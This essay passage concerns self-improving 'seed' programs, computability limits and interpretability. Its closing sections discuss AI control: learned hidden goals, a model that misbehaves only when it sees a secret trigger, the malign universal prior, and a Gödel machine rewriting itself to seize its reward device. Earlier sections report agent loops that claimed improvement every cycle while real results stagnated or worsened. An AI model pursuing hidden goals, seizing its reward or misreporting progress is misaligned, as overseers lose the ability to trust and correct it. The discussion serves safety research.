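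At 630 lines, the script is well short of the 1,000 that Kaarel thinks could start a takeover from a laptop, and at forty characters a line it takes up 25 kilobytes. But it relies on a commercial agent. Karpathy tells users to start Claude or Codex, which run on large models in someone else's data centre. He tested the training on an H100, a data-centre card, though other people have adapted it for MacBooks. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude, but even the seven-billion-weight network mentioned earlier takes up over half a million times as much space as the script.

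The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve. Their human-written code is short given a large model, which is conditional complexity again. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that such discovery systems typically depend on massive closed models and a lot of computing. Its own open-source system, using models that anyone can download, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Such a system doesn't need one company's permission to run, but it still needs a model with billions of weights.

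Karpathy's loop also falls short of self-improvement because the agent improves a small model that never replaces the agent. After a hundred experiments the small model is better, but the same agent starts again the next night. Karpathy introduces the project with a joke from a future in which AI research has reached its 10,205th generation and the code is "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". To get there, the agent would have to improve itself.

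### Closing the loop

Several other systems move in that direction. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by estimating how productive their descendants will be, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot do. The paper calls both systems "fully open-ended", which seems too generous, since a system can rewrite every line of its script and still be limited by the model it uses.

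Changing the model itself is a bigger step, and *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for household tasks that does so on a small scale. By day it works, and by night it studies the record of its work and tries out changes to its own weights. The change it kept has the form

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

where $W$ is one table of weights and $u$ and $v$ are single columns of numbers. If the table is 4,000 by 4,000, the change alters 16 million weights but takes only 8,000 numbers to describe. It corrected a habit in the way the agent began its replies, which mattered because one reply that got cut short led to another.

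The night's work took 7.7 hours on the one graphics processor that already ran the agent, with no separate training program or second model. Of these cases, this is the closest to a seed on a single machine. But the agent wrote many changes to keep one, and it started with a model that others had already trained. On another night, the agent completed more tasks in its own tests, but a check on tasks it had never seen did not confirm the gain. Without that check, the agent would have installed a useless change.

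Other loops have the same weakness. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) kept an agent and its tools fixed and varied only how its work was judged. The agent reported an improvement in every cycle. Judges that saw only its transcript accepted many cycles in which the real result had stayed the same or got worse. When the agent judged its own work, it gradually made its best version worse. The work was better when an outside program measured the real result. *Rehearse* (2026) reports a related problem in loops like Karpathy's, where the agent's judgement of what to try next becomes more definite but less reliable as successes accumulate.

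A reliable outside test seems to matter a great deal, and the loops can be very useful when people have one. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* started an agent from an empty program that gave no answers and had it build software for matching recitations of the Quran to the text. On data kept back for testing, the software did about ten times better than a system people had refined over months, and it replaced that system in the finished product. But someone had to supply the recordings and the score. No one has a comparable score for getting better at everything, and a seed that wrote its own score would have the same problem as the agent that judged itself.

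*AutoResearch-RL* (2026), by contrast, trains an agent to propose experiments on a small language model, and claims that it beats human experts and is still improving after a week of computing. The paper also claims to prove that the process converges to the best result within the range of designs it can reach. If the proof is right, the loop can't improve beyond that result, though it may take a long time to get there. A seed would have to keep extending the range.

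Turing's comparison with nuclear fuel suggests what to measure. Suppose each improvement makes possible further improvements worth $r$ times as much as itself. If $r$ is below one, the total gain from a first improvement of size 1 is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is below one, the gains eventually die away, adding up to twice the first gain at $r = 0.5$ and ten times at $r = 0.9$. The process sustains itself only when $r$ is at least one. Slammer was far above the equivalent threshold for copying until it ran out of machines and network capacity. For self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a fixed designer suggests that $r$ was above zero in their system, but it can't show whether $r$ was close to one. A more direct test would give the first agent and the evolved agent the same number of attempts to improve a third program, then repeat this with each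 new generation. If each generation's advantage over the last kept shrinking, the loop would be fading even while its scores were still rising.

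## Small programs and networks that resist explanation

A seed program could be short and still be hard to understand. Some public programs much shorter than a seed fit in seven bytes, yet nobody knows whether they will ever stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Suppose a program $H$ could. Then a second program could run $H$ on its own code and do the opposite of what $H$ predicts, looping forever if $H$ predicts that it will stop and stopping if $H$ predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

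In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything people would want to know about what a program does. Suppose a checker could read any program's code and determine whether the program will ever send a file over the internet. For any program $p$, we can write a new one that first runs $p$ with the network switched off, then switches the network on and sends a file. The new program sends a file if and only if $p$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't work for properties of the text, such as whether the code contains the word "password".

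Verifying a seed may still be possible, because both theorems rule out only a single method that is right about every program. They allow a method that is right about most programs and returns "unknown" for the rest, or a proof about one particular program. Programmers can also use a restricted language in which every program stops, or write a program and a proof about it together. If the question has a time limit, such as whether a program sends a file in its first trillion steps, anyone can answer it by running the program in a sealed copy of its surroundings.

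Strictly speaking, the halting problem doesn't apply to a real computer on its own, because its memory is finite. It must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But 16 gigabytes of memory have about $2^{137\text{ billion}}$ possible states, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

### Busy beavers

The mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a game in 1962. The game uses Turing machines, which are simple enough to write out in full. Each has an endless tape of cells containing 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a few rules, called states. Each rule has one instruction for a cell containing 0 and another for a cell containing 1. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, the instruction for a 0 is to change it to a 1, move one step to the right and go to rule C.

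Every machine starts on a tape full of zeros. Some stop and others run forever. The busy beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any $n$-state machine takes before stopping.

| States | Bits needed to write down a machine | Most steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | unknown |

The six-state number is larger than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

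No general method can compute $S(n)$. If one existed, it would solve the halting problem, because an $n$-state machine still running after $S(n)$ steps will never halt. Each value therefore needs its own proof. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of that case in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

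Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989. A modern computer can run all 47 million of its steps in about a second, so its behavior was never in doubt. Proving that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops was harder, and took until 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. Hundreds of people contributed to it online, most of them without an academic position and some without ever giving their real names.

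There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. Leaving out duplicates and variations in rules that a machine never uses reduces them to 181,385,789. The team then wrote "deciders", programs that try to work out whether a machine stops but may not reach an answer. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's current one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For example, if a machine stops only when it reads a 0 in state E, a proof that it always reads a 1 in that state is enough to show that it runs forever, without knowing anything else about what it does.

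The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, so each of these needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine itself takes up 44 bits. A program called Coq, which checks every step of a formal proof, has verified the whole argument.

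So people can analyse every program of this size, even though no general method exists. But the amount of work varied enormously between programs of the same length.

### Antihydra

Nobody has yet solved the six-state case. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines, not counting equivalent ones, that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever. The most famous is Antihydra, which a contributor called mxdys noticed in June 2024.

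In one sense people already know what Antihydra is doing, because they have its table of rules. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, compares this kind of knowledge to describing a pocket calculator by its transistors. A more useful description says what the calculator computes. Researchers soon found one for Antihydra, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* sets out with a proof. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

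1. Start with the number 8 and a score of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the score. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. Stop if the score is $-1$.
4. Multiply the number by 1.5, round down, and go back to step 2.

Antihydra's numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and its score goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. The program stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

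If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the chance $P(n)$ of ever reaching $-1$ from a score of $n$ would satisfy

$$P(n)=\tfrac12P(n+2)+\tfrac12P(n-1),\qquad P(-1)=1$$

The solution that shrinks as the score grows is

$$P(n)=\left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{n+1}\approx0.618^{\,n+1}$$

Researchers have followed Antihydra for $2^{38}$ rounds, or about 275 billion, and its score has passed 137 billion. By this formula, its chance of ever stopping is less than one in $10^{28\text{ billion}}$. Busy beaver researchers say it "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") runs forever.

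Nobody has been able to prove it, because that would require proving that the even and odd numbers keep appearing as randomly as heads and tails in coin tosses. The question is close to old unsolved problems about the powers of 3/2. John Conway proved in 1972 that no general method can predict the fate of every sequence in a broad class with similar rules, but his result doesn't rule out settling this particular case.

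Whether people understand Antihydra depends on what they want to know. They can say what it will do for billions of rounds and why, and they are almost certain that it never stops, which is enough for most practical purposes. But probability arguments don't always give such a clear answer. Another six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of stopping. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a poor model can give a 100% chance of stopping to a machine that has been proved never to stop.

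Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used Google's Gemini model to find descriptions like Antihydra's automatically. Their system runs a machine, compresses the contents of its tape into repeated blocks, uses Gemini to generate candidate rules for how the blocks change, and proves those rules formally. It found exact rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. No one yet knows whether those machines stop. The system found the rules from each machine's behaviour, and needed the table of states, which is the machine's full source code, only to run the machine and check the proof.

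### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Nobody designed Antihydra, which came from a list of all possible machines. But people have also designed small machines without being able to tell whether they ever stop. One, with 25 states, tests Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It checks these numbers in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't. The machine is easy to understand, but knowing whether it stops would mean settling the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

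A more extreme machine goes through every possible proof in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency, so nobody can prove from its axioms that the machine runs forever.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described a machine with 7,910 states for which these axioms don't settle whether it ever halts. The result relied on a theorem with no published proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states in August 2025. Four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026 reduced it to 215, and ChatGPT helped with two of them. A table of 215 states takes about 4,200 bits,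 or just over half a kilobyte. The smallest possible number of states is between 6 and 215, and Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

These results have less to do with understanding than they seem to. The people who built the ZF machine know what every part is for, and they could change it to search for a different contradiction. They lack a proof, from one particular set of axioms, of what it will do over infinite time, but someone who accepts stronger axioms can supply one.

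### Computational irreducibility

Even a program that is certain to stop may be unpredictable in practice, because the quickest way to find out what it does is to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility in the 1980s. His best-known examples are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule lists the next value for each of the eight possible combinations, so it fits in one byte.

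Under Wolfram's Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces a regular pattern of nested triangles, and you can find any cell in the billionth row with a short calculation, without working out the rows before it. The central cell, for example, is 0 in every row after the first. Rule 30 differs only slightly. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. From the same start, the central column looks random, and nobody knows a much faster way to find its billionth entry than computing the rows.

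Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, either. Calling a program irreducible usually means only that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. That matters because Antihydra's rules looked equally unpromising until researchers found the description above. Each round in that description replaces a number of machine steps that grows with the square of the number on the tape. A method by the mathematician Greg Kuperberg computes a large batch of rounds at once.

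Some questions are easy to answer even when no shortcut exists. The pattern under Rule 30 can't spread by more than one cell per step in either direction, so a cell a thousand places from the start must still be 0 after 999 steps. If a seed were irreducible, people would have to run it to learn its exact future, but they might still prove that certain things won't happen.

### A chip with a full wiring diagram

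In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what people can learn from complete measurements of a working system, rather than from its rules, as with Turing machines. Neuroscientists often hope that enough data about a brain would reveal how it works. To test this, Jonas and Kording applied the field's standard methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. It dates from the 1970s, has about 3,500 transistors, and ran early home computers and game consoles. They used a simulation that recorded every transistor and wire while the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

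One method was to disable one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. Each of these performs a tiny part of some general operation, such as addition, that the game happens to need at that moment, though by the usual reasoning one might be called a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of a point on the screen, although none of them serves to represent brightness. Other methods detected real features, including the chip's clock signal, but no method revealed how the chip is organized, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and a decoder that controls them.

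The study is good evidence that complete data and a standard set of analyses aren't enough to understand a system. It doesn't show that someone without the designs couldn't understand the chip. The simulation existed only because enthusiasts had photographed a real 6502 and traced its circuits, and an engineer can recognize an adder in a tracing like that. Engineers know what to look for because people build chips from a small number of standard parts. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a brain or a trained network.

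### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has looked for the point at which trained networks become too complicated to explain fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

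Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation must estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. ARC then counts the bits of surprise that remain. A check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and two numbers that agree to within one part in $2^{11}$ add 11 bits. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing the weights, roughly how strongly training selected them from all possible settings. If the total is higher, the explanation relies on coincidences that training doesn't account for, so it is still missing some of the network's structure.

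The smallest network of this kind that ARC discusses has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain it, ARC checks the signs of all 10 weights and the sizes of four of them, which adds 14 bits. Four more comparisons add 4 bits, and two close agreements add 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the effort that went into training, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

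| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC fully understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no |

The network with 432 weights takes up 1.7 kilobytes at four bytes a weight. ARC knows quite a lot about it, including a neat account of five of its 16 neurons. For example, one neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that are hard to describe this way, and small errors in the approximations build up. Checking every case separately works for the smallest network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list.

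ARC's researchers nevertheless wrote a better network by hand. It uses the same idea with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time. This result is odd if understanding something means being able to build it, which is close to the standard that Lillicrap and Kording suggested. People can write a network that does the task well and still can't fully explain the one that training produced.

The existing rough explanation of how the 432-weight network stores its running record would satisfy a less demanding standard. ARC's question matters more when rare failures matter, because a rough account of how a network usually works may not cover the one input in a million on which it behaves differently.

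### Networks that people have decoded

Researchers have had more success with the networks mentioned earlier that add numbers as on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that adds on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it represents each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which makes 420 degrees in total, or one full turn and 60 more, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network combines the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

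$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

It does this for several waves of different frequencies, so that only the correct answer scores well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing waves from the network's calculation. The network's answers became far less accurate without the waves that the explanation relies on, but not without the others.

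Researchers later found that training doesn't always produce this method. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they varied the width of such networks and how strongly the networks used attention, a mechanism for combining inputs. At certain values the networks switched abruptly from the "Clock" method to one called "Pizza", which averages the two positions on the circle. The average of 9 and 5 points towards 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is again 2 o'clock. When two numbers are nearly opposite, their average is close to the centre and gives little information. Some networks combined the results of several imperfect copies of this method, and others used methods that didn't involve a circle.

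The training data and the task were the same each time, so someone who had read only the short training program would know that the network was going to learn to add, but probably not how.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated part of this work in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, turns a small trained network into Python code. It converts the network's internal numbers into whole numbers, treats each combination as a state with fixed rules for moving to the next, and searches for a short formula for those rules. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Neither solved the remaining 19. All the tasks had an algorithm to find, such as adding binary numbers, so the success rate is weak evidence of how MIPS would do on networks trained for tasks like recognizing cats.

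Even a correct account of how a network works may not reveal the rule its designers wanted it to learn. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer from a public contest to find both the network's mechanism and the rule that had produced its training labels. The solvers worked out the mechanism but not the rule. They argued that the network had never learned the rule, so nobody could read it from the weights.

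Jane Street, a trading firm, published a harder puzzle with a network that people had designed by hand. The network took text as input and almost always output 0. A student called Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so training couldn't have produced them. The last two layers checked whether 16 numbers matched a fixed list. He spent days simplifying the rest, reducing about two million nodes to 75,000. He then gave the problem to a solver that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, but it got stuck.

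He made progress by instead thinking about what the designer would choose. A good puzzle needs a calculation that is hard to reverse, and the obvious candidates are hash functions, which scramble a text into a short code. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, so he compared the network's internal values with the outputs of common hash functions and found that md5 matched. He could then match neurons with individual variables in the md5 algorithm.

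Knowing the algorithm didn't tell him which text would give the required code. He had to try pairs of English words until one worked, which was possible only because the designers had chosen an easy answer. He also discovered that the network computed md5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters. When he told Jane Street, he learned that the error was an accident. The designers didn't know everything their network did, even though they had written every weight for a reason.

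### What separates the cases

A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts, though it is only a few dozen bits long, while Alex decoded a network with around two million nodes. He was helped greatly by the fact that people had designed the network, since people reuse familiar parts and choose them for a purpose that someone else can guess. Human design also makes the 6502 and the machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture easier to understand. Nothing in training or exhaustive search favors familiar parts, although these processes sometimes produce a neat method anyway, as happened with the adding networks.

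A network in AlgZoo is hard to explain because many weights interact at once. The halting problem is not a factor, since the network reads at most a short list and then stops. Each step of Antihydra is easy to follow, but the program is hard to explain because there is no limit on the number of steps. A seed could be hard to explain for both reasons if it ran a large learned model inside a loop that continued for as long as its computer did.

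People can still answer some well-chosen questions about these systems. They know that the md5 network compares a scrambled text with a fixed code, and they can run it on any input, but they can't easily work backwards from the code to the text. They can't say what Rule 30's central cell will be a billion steps later, although they know its pattern won't reach a distant cell within a given time. Similarly, a seed's programmers might be able to prove that its first version never changes a certain file, but have no idea what its hundredth successor will be good at. Their best chance of answering a question about the seed's whole future is to design the program around that question from the start, because they have no reason to expect that a proof exists for an arbitrary program, or that anyone could find it.

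## Whether a short program is easier to control

People can control something without understanding it, or understand it without being able to control it. A good fence keeps a dog in the garden even if the owner has no idea why the dog barks at some visitors and not others. A driver whose car starts to slide on ice may know where it will go, why, and how winter tyres would have changed that, but still be unable to stop it.

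The people who write a seed could be in either position. They might expect a short program to be easier to control than a long one, because it has less room for an unintended goal and is easier to prove things about.

### Does choosing the shortest program remove hidden goals?

When people choose a program by its results, through training or search, the program may pursue a goal of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this "mesa-optimization", also known as inner optimization. They ask when it will happen and how the program's goal will differ from the one people selected it for. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want food, comfort and status for their own sake, and many use contraception.

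Testing can miss a hidden goal. In a discussion of his essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagines a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers can't trigger the bad behaviour because they don't know the factors.

The superintelligence search described earlier returns the shortest program that passes its test. Hubinger explains in his essay why choosing by length could favour programs with hidden goals.

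1. Many short programs are powerful optimizers. They combine a simple goal with a general method of pursuing it, and they can use a huge amount of computing.
2. If the test is hard enough, the shortest program that passes is probably one of these.
3. Many of them would do well on the test whatever their goal, because passing gives them a chance to pursue it later.
4. Most simple goals are not ones that people would want a powerful program to have.

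The last step is the weakest, because "give correct answers" is also a simple goal, and nobody knows how often a search would find that goal instead of a worse one. Hubinger adds that the argument doesn't apply directly to real machine learning.

Limiting a program's length doesn't rule out that it will behave well at first and badly later. Mark Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a program containing a capable reasoner doesn't need extra code to tell it when to switch, because the reasoner can work out the strategy for itself.

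### Minimal circuits

Short programs may have room for hidden goals because they can run for so long. Even ten lines of code can run for a trillion years. Paul Christiano therefore asked in *Open question* (2018) what would happen if people selected for the least computation instead of the shortest program. He framed the question in terms of circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates without loops. Each gate works only once, so the number of gates measures the computation, and a circuit of a million gates stops after a million operations.

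Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would have no hidden goal. Suppose a circuit of a million gates uses 10,000 of them to compute whether predicting well serves its hidden goal, and the answer during testing is always "yes". A circuit with that answer built in would do just as well with 990,000 gates, and its answer could never change.

Christiano couldn't turn this into a proof. The natural method would be to take any circuit with a hidden goal and show how to build a smaller one without that goal. But the circuit might scramble its reasoning, as encryption scrambles a message, so thoroughly that no efficient method could find the part to remove. He also thought the question mattered mainly for the ideas needed to answer it, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs as well.

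Hubinger's essay replies with a construction that gives the opposite answer if two assumptions hold.

1. Take a large set of tasks that come with their own examples, such as "here are 100 labelled photographs, now label this one". Assume that the smallest circuit that does well across the set works by learning. It uses the examples to search for a model, then runs that model.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a model with a hidden goal.
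3. Combine the tasks into one big task that picks one of them at random at the start and then stays with it.
4. If there are $n$ tasks, each equally likely, and $V_i(C)$ is the score of circuit $C$ on task $i$, its expected score on the big task is

$$V(C)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(C)$$

This is also its average score across the original set, so the smallest circuit that does well on the big task is the one from step 1.

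5. On some inputs, that circuit finds and runs a model with a hidden goal.

Christiano's reasoning applies to the circuit but not to the model it finds, because the quickest way to find a working model won't necessarily lead to the one that runs fastest.

A commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a direct solution, which would probably need less computation. On this view, the smallest circuit could just contain the answers. Hubinger says that storing answers no longer gives the smallest circuit when there are enough tasks. If storing the solution to one task takes 1,000 gates and a general learner takes ten million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter answered that a circuit could contain good rules of thumb instead of a list of answers, and would still not need to learn.

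Another commenter noticed that the proof would work for any property of a circuit's behaviour, because it uses no facts about hidden goals. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can have the property, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. The case for expecting hidden goals still depends on the two assumptions, and nobody has given an example of a minimal circuit with a hidden goal.

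The same problem would arise with a seed that builds successors. Developers would need to select a program that has no hidden goal and that selects for the same property when it searches for its successor. Hubinger calls this "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it as an open problem.

### Agents inside a very short program

Yudkowsky's 500-bit program, described at the start, simulates civilizations that are sealed off from the outside world. In 2016 Christiano argued that such civilizations might influence people outside if those people used the program's output to make decisions.

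His argument concerns the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses in a modified form to weigh possible worlds. It gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict what follows 0101, someone compares $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$. Christiano's argument then runs as follows.

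1. Someone bases an important decision on the prior's predictions of, say, what a camera will record.
2. The prior includes every program. Some very short ones simulate a simple universe and output whatever happens at a particular place in it.
3. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent agents evolve and spread through it.
4. Some of them realize that their physics is simple, so their universe has a lot of weight in the prior. They work out where people in other universes are relying on the prior, and make their own universe output what those people's cameras record.
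5. Their universe keeps its weight because its predictions are accurate, while programs that predict badly drop out. When an important decision comes, the agents change the output to influence it.

Xu estimates how short such a program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take as little as six bytes in a language that suits them, and up to 96 in others. He allows eight bytes for a starting pattern of 64 cells and two for saying which cell to read and how often. With the six-byte rules, the total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate, because nobody has found one of that size that leads to intelligent life.

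The agents' program competes with an honest program, which predicts the camera by describing our physics and then picking out that camera from everything else in the universe. Picking it out takes many bits. The agents look only for important decisions, which narrows the choice of camera, so their program needs fewer bits for this step. If their program ends up 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it has about a million times the weight.

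One good objection is that the inhabitants of the simulated universe can't tell from inside it which cell the program reads. Xu thinks they could work out the simplest places to read from and use many of them at once, but they would still be guessing.

The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that no program can compute the universal prior. The agents live inside a program, so they can't run the prior or simulate anyone who does. This means they can't predict how the prior will be used, even though they can influence it. They could predict how people would use a practical approximation by simulating them, but they couldn't influence the approximation, because it would favour fast programs and theirs is extremely slow. A commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, just as an expert advising a government can guess how officials will judge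 the advice without building a copy of the government.

Wyeth used to reject the argument, and in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he explains why he now takes it more seriously. The universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world, so under that prior there is no particular reason to expect the predictor's observations to come from a robot or a brain on an inhabited planet. A universe whose agents are looking for predictors explains that apparent coincidence. Wyeth compares this to arguing "I think, therefore God exists". He still lists many obstacles. For example, the agents' universe has to produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take too many bits, and the agents have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior probably isn't dangerous in practice.

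A mild penalty on slow programs helps only a little. The version Xu discusses adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as Levin complexity does. This adds only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, for a program that runs for $10^{120}$ steps. A fixed limit on the number of steps would exclude that program completely, and any search on a real computer has such a limit.

Nobody needs to worry that a short program running on a desktop computer contains a civilization. The argument matters here because it gives a reason to doubt that a tiny program is too small to contain anyone's goals.

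### Changing only what has been proved useful

Proof offers a different kind of control. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which goes through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them. The program aims to maximize its expected total reward from the present time $t$ to the end of its life at time $T$:

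$$u=E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}r(\tau)\right]$$

It makes a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now})>u(\text{keep the current code})$$

A program that keeps its current code also keeps searching for a better rewrite, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting for one isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher too, but according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), it can't alter the parts of memory that the hardware reserves for the clock and incoming data.

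The guarantee depends on the program's initial axioms, which describe its hardware, its code, how its environment may respond, and what counts as reward. If the description of the environment is wrong, the program can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid. Schmidhuber also accepts that the program must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful.

In practice, finding the proofs may be impossible. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that nobody had built a Gödel machine. It argues that the programmer would need great foresight to supply sufficiently powerful axioms, or else would have to accept a search that probably takes too much computation. Each proof also has to cover the effects of all later rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine described earlier avoids these problems by testing its changes instead of proving anything about them, but it loses the guarantee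 that a proof would provide.

Even a working Gödel machine would be safe only if its reward were safe. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the machine proved that seizing the device that sets those bits would bring more reward than doing its job, it would rewrite itself to seize the device, and its proof that the change was optimal would be correct.

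### Checking a proof instead of understanding the program

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful software should carry a proof that it meets a formal specification, and that hardware should run only software with such a proof. AI systems would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proofs. With help from AI, people would keep control of the specification, which determines what the proofs must show.

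Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligence "can't do what's provably impossible". Their proposal would let people control a program without understanding it, because a short checker can verify a proof that no person could follow, even if the system that wrote the proof can't be trusted.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people finally use generally won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. A verified operating-system core called seL4 already exists, though they say it took "gargantuan effort" to produce. They hope AI will make such work routine.

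Shortness helps to some extent because a proof has less code to cover. But a short program can still need a long proof. The proof for the 44-bit machine mentioned in the previous section runs to almost 7,000 lines. If a short seed learns a large model, the proof must also cover every model the seed might learn, or rely on a fixed part of the program that limits what any of those models can do.

Critics of provable safety say the difficulty lies in the specification and in the model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which came out before Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof about a real system has to assume some theory of physics and may become irrelevant when physicists revise that theory.

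Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA-synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, and biochemical design software to produce only designs that are provably safe for people. Someone would first have to define mathematically which molecules harm a human body, and the proof would be no better than that definition. They acknowledge that requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" are hard to formalize, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

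Even a specification that is easy to write can leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have stopped anyone from guessing that code.

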